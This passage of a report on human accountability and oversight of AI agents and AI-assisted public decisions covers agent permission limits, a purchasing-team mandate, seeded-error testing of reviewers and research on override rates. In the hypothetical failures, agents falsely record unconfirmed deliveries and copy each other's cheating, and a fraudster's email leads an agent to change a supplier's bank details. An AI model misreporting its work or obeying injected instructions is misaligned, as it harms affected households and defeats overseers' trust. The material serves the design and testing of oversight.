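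The guidance is most useful on limiting what agents can do. It recommends controls that make an action impossible over written instructions telling an agent not to take it. It also says agents should have only the access they need for the task, and no more than the person who authorised them has. People should approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and organisations should regularly check that these approvals still work. The May 2026 version expands on the risks of agents working together, such as a customer service agent offering refunds that another agent blocks.

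Dayos, a business software company, for example, sorts its internal IT requests by risk. An agent handles the 60% that are easy to reverse, such as password resets. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This keeps the number of proposed fixes low enough for an engineer to read each one, if the company sorts the requests correctly.

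IMDA's framework is weaker on who answers for what an agent does. IMDA recommends tying an agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. But a supervising agent can't bear moral responsibility, and a department gives an affected person nobody in particular to question. The framework's illustration divides duties among groups such as product and cybersecurity teams, so an organisation still has to name the responsible people itself. The case studies describe what companies do but don't test whether anyone can answer when an agent causes harm.

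### A mandate for a purchasing team

Suppose the benefits agency buys beds, cookers and fridges for families moving into unfurnished flats. Ten AI agents compare prices, place orders and confirm deliveries, using a shared log. They handle about 200 orders a day at an average of £150, or £30,000 in total. The head of purchasing signs this mandate:

| Part | What the mandate says |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get each household the items on its approved list within five working days at a fair price. For homes with young children, speed matters more than price |
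| Permissions | Read approved lists, compare prices and order from 30 approved suppliers. No access to benefit claims |
| Spending limit | £400 per order, £5,000 per supplier per day and £35,000 per day overall |
| Forbidden acts | Splitting orders to stay under a limit, changing a supplier's bank details, or confirming a delivery without the household's reply |
| Stopping conditions | All ten agents stop if spending reaches the daily limit, if payments don't match the log, or if any agent performs a forbidden act |
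| Events that return to a person | An order over £400, a price twice the usual one, an item nobody can deliver in time, or a complaint from a household |

The goal mentions more than saving money because the die-roll experiments suggested that a vague goal can encourage cheating. The payment system should enforce the spending limits and the list of suppliers, so that an agent can't ignore them. If 3% of orders go back to a person, that means six a day, or an hour's work at ten minutes each. The head of purchasing also needs time every Friday to look for patterns across the week's orders.

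In the first failure, the agents give the cheapest supplier as many orders as the £5,000 daily limit allows, about 33 a day, and that supplier leaves everything at the street door. Disabled tenants on upper floors can't get their fridges upstairs. Every order complies with the mandate, which doesn't mention carrying goods into the home. The head of purchasing has to answer for that omission. She may well deserve no blame if she notices the pattern in her first weekly check and corrects the mandate, but she deserves blame if she ignores complaints for six weeks.

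In the second, a fraudster emails an agent and gets it to change a supplier's bank details and send twelve payments of £390, £4,680 in all. The payments fall within the spending limits, but the mandate forbade the change of bank details. If the provider supplied a technical block and then disabled it by mistake in an update, the engineer named in its contract must answer on its behalf. If the agency's head of IT relied only on the agents' written instructions to enforce the rule, the head of IT must answer for that. The head of purchasing still owes the unpaid supplier an explanation. On Baum and colleagues' view, several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm, so the head of purchasing's duty to explain doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility.

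The third failure starts when one agent marks a bed as delivered because the supplier says it is on its way. An automatic check accepts the entry because the "delivered" box is ticked. Other agents mark beds as delivered in the same way, following that example in the log, and within a week the log contains 90 deliveries that no household has confirmed. A purchasing officer noticed and rejected one of the false entries, but she isn't to blame for the rest because she had no access to the other agents' work.

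The named owner of the shared log and the automatic check must answer. If the agency never named an owner, the head of purchasing, who signed a mandate for the whole team, must answer instead. The provider must also answer if it knew its agents copied each other's cheating and didn't warn the agency. Someone at the agency also has to phone all 90 households, because the log can't show which ones have a bed.

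## Testing whether human responsibility is real

The purchasing mandate names someone to answer for each of these failures, but the agency won't know whether those people can answer for them until it asks. It can ask before a bed is missing. Named owners, review screens and rights of appeal all depend on assumptions about what people will do, and an agency can check most of them in a few weeks.

### Four measurements that people confuse

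Researchers who study human responsibility measure several different things, and readers often draw broader conclusions than the results support.

| What researchers measure | Usual method | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| How responsible people feel | Reviewers rate themselves | Claims about motivation and morale | That reviewers had control or caught errors |
| Whom observers blame | People read a story and rate those involved | Predictions of whom the public or a jury may blame | That those people deserve it |
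| Whether reviewers catch errors | Known errors, or later outcomes | Claims that review protects people | That anyone will answer for the errors that get through |
| Whether anyone explains, repairs or bears consequences | Records, interviews and drills | Claims that a harmed person can get reasons and a remedy | That harm is rare |

Feelings are the easiest to measure, but they can mislead. In the drone study, people with more buttons felt more responsible for a crash that nobody could have prevented. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar mismatch among people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new screen listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An agency that installed such a screen and only surveyed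 its officers would probably conclude that the screen worked.

Managers' accounts of their own organisations have the same weakness. The ICO's draft impact assessment cites research in which 84% of organisations adopting AI said they checked its output, and 67% reported significant checking. A manager whose reviewers spend 25 seconds on each case could honestly say that the organisation checks the output.

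Watching what people do is better than asking them, but counting how often they agree with an AI isn't enough. An officer who accepts everything from a model that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but will catch none of its errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is following the advice. It defines *appropriate* reliance as following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Of the 22 studies it reviews, 20 used novices, so even the better measurements provide little evidence about experienced staff.

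The hardest evidence to find is whether anyone explains a harmful decision, repairs the damage or bears the consequences. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Evidence of people answering for harm comes mainly from courts, journalists and inquiries such as the Robodebt commission. These sources describe in detail what happened after a particular failure, but they do not show how often failures end that way.

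### What the agency can count

The easiest check is to compare how often officers override the model with how often it is wrong. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of claims and officers override it on 0.2%. In 10,000 claims, that would mean 500 errors and 20 overrides. Even if every override corrected an error, officers would have caught only 20 of the 500 errors, or 4%.

The agency needs a trustworthy error rate for this. It can ask experienced caseworkers to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's recommendations. If they find 15 errors in 300 claims, the estimated error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 8%. At 3%, the officers could have caught at most 7% of the errors, which is still very few.

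The time spent on each case is also easy to collect. If reading the payslips takes three minutes and most refusals take thirty seconds, reviewers are making most refusals without reading the payslips. A long time is much weaker evidence that someone read them, because software usually records how long a file was open, not whether anyone was looking at it.

### Planting errors

An agency can directly measure how well reviewers catch errors by putting known mistakes, called seeded errors, into their caseloads. Airport X-ray machines have done something similar for years, inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags. The benefits agency could copy an old file, change the name, add another person's wages and let the model's refusal appear in an officer's queue. It should tell officers that it does this, but not when. One named person must keep a list of the planted files and remove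 each one before it leads to a letter or a payment.

Suppose officers catch 4 of 20 seeded errors. The observed rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%, so review might catch very few errors or nearly half of them. If officers catch 20 of 100, the interval narrows to about 13% to 29%, and the agency can fairly conclude that most errors of this kind get through.

Planting four errors a day among 400 claims would produce 100 planted errors in five weeks. Each of the ten officers would see only ten of them, so the result would describe the office as a whole and couldn't be used to rank officers. An officer who caught two of her ten could have a true detection rate anywhere between 3% and 56%.

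The agency should record why officers missed each error. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions work. If the payslips weren't in the file, no officer could have caught the mistake. If an officer noticed it but the payments stopped anyway, the agency has to fix its software. It should also check how often officers overturn correct refusals, since someone who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error.

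Planting too many errors can make reviewers look better than they are. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If a model already gets five claims in a hundred wrong, planting one more error per hundred barely changes how often reviewers see errors.

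### Asking for reasons and running a drill

The senior caseworker who questions officers about two claims a day can use those conversations as a test. The caseworker hides the score and the model's explanation, leaves the claimant's documents on the screen, and asks the officer why she refused the claim. An officer who can explain the refusal only with the AI's text in front of her is in the same position as Herbert, the executive who rejected an applicant on a hiring system's advice.

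A fluent explanation isn't proof, though. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. So the caseworker should ask questions with checkable answers, such as which employer paid the wages, and ask what evidence would have changed the decision.

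Interviews can show whether people's understanding of their responsibilities matches the agency's map. An auditor should ask each person separately what they answer for, what they could change today, and who last asked them to explain something. If the head of data and the head of housing each name the other as the owner of record matching, the agency has found a gap in responsibility that it can close before a wrong match leads to someone losing their flat.

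For the drill, the agency takes one harmful decision, such as the refusal based on another man's wages, and gives an outsider only the letter and phone number the claimant would have had. The outsider tries to find out who made the decision and why, get it corrected, and learn whether the same fault affected anyone else. Meanwhile, someone inside the agency traces the decision back from the officer to the owners of the threshold and the record matching, then to the provider's engineer. Both write down how long each step took and where they got stuck.

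The agency should base the time limit for a correction on how soon the error could cause harm. If people can lose their homes within two months, a correction that takes ten weeks is a failure, even if everyone was helpful. To test whether people face consequences for errors, an auditor can look up the last few serious ones and check what the people responsible had to explain, repair or give up. A drill is a poor test of this because nobody faces consequences in a rehearsal.

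### Why frequent overrides prove little

A low override rate can prove that reviewers miss most errors, but reviewers with a high rate may miss most of them too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An officer who overrides 100 at random will, on average, correct five errors and reverse 95 correct recommendations, raising the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 140. A colleague who overrides 40 and is right about 35 of them reduces the number from 50 to 20.

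Bail decisions provide real but historical evidence, since the risk scores judges used all predate 2025 and were mostly simple formulas. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a US city where judges could overrule an algorithm. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release people and 54% of its recommendations to detain them. These overrides suggest that the judges were thinking independently, but 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and most made override decisions no better than random.

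The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They paid attention to useful facts that it didn't consider, such as drug problems. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by irrelevant events. They released fewer people after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant who was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, departing from the score was often sensible. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial covering 1,891 bail hearings there. In about half of them, the judge saw a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without payment. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 24% of those hearings, and in 30% of the hearings where the judge hadn't seen it. Since disagreement was more common when the judge hadn't seen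 the recommendation, the 24% on its own isn't evidence of careful checking.

Showing the judge the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but following it automatically would have made them worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble. To establish this, the researchers had to address the *selective labels problem*, which arises because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. If a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it.

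Random assignment solves part of this problem, because the share of people who would behave well if released should be about the same in both groups. So if the judge releases fewer such people after seeing the score, the number given cash bail unnecessarily must have risen by the same amount. The benefits agency has a similar problem, because it never hears from most people it wrongly refuses. It could show the model's recommendation for a random half of claims and compare the results.

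Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges not require money bail for people with low or moderate risk scores, without changing how the scores were calculated. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. A likely explanation is that judges could now share the blame for mistakes with whoever had designed the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) similarly model a recommendation as a default with a penalty for departing from it. An override rate can therefore fall because reviewers fear blame, even if they check just as carefully.

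Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from a review of such studies that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, with no evidence of over-reliance. In one study, the influence of the recommendations fell over time. These findings count against a common reading of Green's critique, that reviewers always defer to machines. But the research comes overwhelmingly from the United States, and judges are unusually independent, so a benefits officer with a speed target might behave differently.

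### Overseers who discriminate

A reviewer can resist an AI's advice and still let its bias through. In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment. Participants chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

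Of the participants, 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the generic AI group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed its AI about as much as the fair AI group did. Participants without an AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

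Participants did not follow the AI blindly. Even when it clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they partly used their freedom to favour the kinds of people they already preferred. An auditor who checked only override rates would have seen people judging independently and missed the discrimination. An accuracy test would have missed it too, because the generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one (about 92% against 85%).

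The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer's perspective and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The choices were artificial and the AI was simple even for 2023. But an agency could repeat the test cheaply by planting pairs of test claims among real ones, differing only in the claimant's name or nationality, and comparing the decisions.

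### Child protection and medicine

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created a seeded-error test. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and for a time the tool showed some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. The workers also knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records. This is historical evidence about one tool, but it supports giving officers the payslips as well as the score.

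Randomised trials have since tested whether such tools help children. Grimon and Mills (2025) report in *Better Together?* that giving child-protection workers an algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% in a trial with a sample of 4,681. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, evaluated 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

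These are strong results about outcomes, and a county could reasonably adopt such a tool because of them. It would still need the drill to test whether a parent could get a mistaken record corrected and find out who decided to investigate the family.

The same distinction applies to breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI sorted mammograms so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk scores. Radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, and did 44% fewer readings. The trial began in 2021, so it also tested an older AI system. It shows that radiologists using AI can find more cancers with fewer readings, but it didn't test whether a radiologist could explain a missed cancer to a patient.

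Doctors look less reliable when researchers plant errors in the AI's advice. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which wrong AI answers similarly lowered dermatologists' accuracy. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but doctors could then get even less practice at noticing them.

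### Loss of skill

A reviewer who passes a test at launch may fail it two years later. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres introduced an AI detection tool and some after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Nobody assigned patients at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop, but a drop this large is still a serious warning.

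*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between narrow and broad loss of skill. People who rely on calculators may get worse at mental arithmetic, but calculators are almost always right. Relying on language models may weaken reading, reasoning and judgement, which people need to notice when a model is wrong.

Before the model launches, the benefits agency should measure how well officers decide claims without it, and repeat the measurement every six months. If ten officers each decide ten closed claims, the agency gets 100 decisions to compare. A drop in performance would mean that officers are losing the knowledge they need to catch errors while still having the duty to catch them. New officers need particular attention because they may never have learned to decide claims without the model.

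### Why compliance is hard to test

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't specify how to test whether people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the overseers have had training and a warning about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This costs little, but an office could meet every requirement on the list even if its overseers never caught an error.

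The alternative is to watch overseers work with the system and see whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. This measures oversight directly, but it takes money and expertise that a small organisation may not have. Results from one office may not apply to another, and it is unclear whether an organisation should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. Because a checklist can also give a clear but wrong result, it seems safer to run at least a small test with planted errors every time a refusal could make someone lose their home.

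Some requirements also have no agreed right answer. No system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so an auditor may be unable to say whether an override was correct. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see the same difficulty in proving automation bias and think expert testimony is the only workable method for now. The benefits agency can plant test cases of mistaken identity, where the right answer is clear. For the last hardship grant, it can test only whether the decision-maker considered both families and can defend the choice.

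Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can justify it afterwards as the best available. The agency can guard against this by deciding beforehand how it will respond to each test result. For example, it could commit to stopping automated refusal recommendations if officers catch fewer than half of 100 seeded errors.

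### Gaming the tests

People who know how an organisation measures them can improve the numbers without improving the work. Officers can meet a 5% override target by overturning a few doubtful cases each week, and a six-minute minimum per case by leaving files open while they do something else. They may learn to recognise planted files by the invented names and warn each other, or ask a chatbot to write their reasons. Managers can cheat too, by planting only obvious errors or announcing the drill a week ahead.

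Using several measures together helps, because a trick that improves one often leaves another unchanged. An officer can raise her time per case by leaving files open, but that won't help her catch a stranger's wages. The agency should base its planted errors on recent real mistakes and change them often. It shouldn't attach bonuses or penalties to individual officers' results, because ten errors each are too few to judge them fairly and they would have a reason to cheat. The person who plants the errors should report to an auditor and not to the head of housing support, whose own arrangement is being tested.
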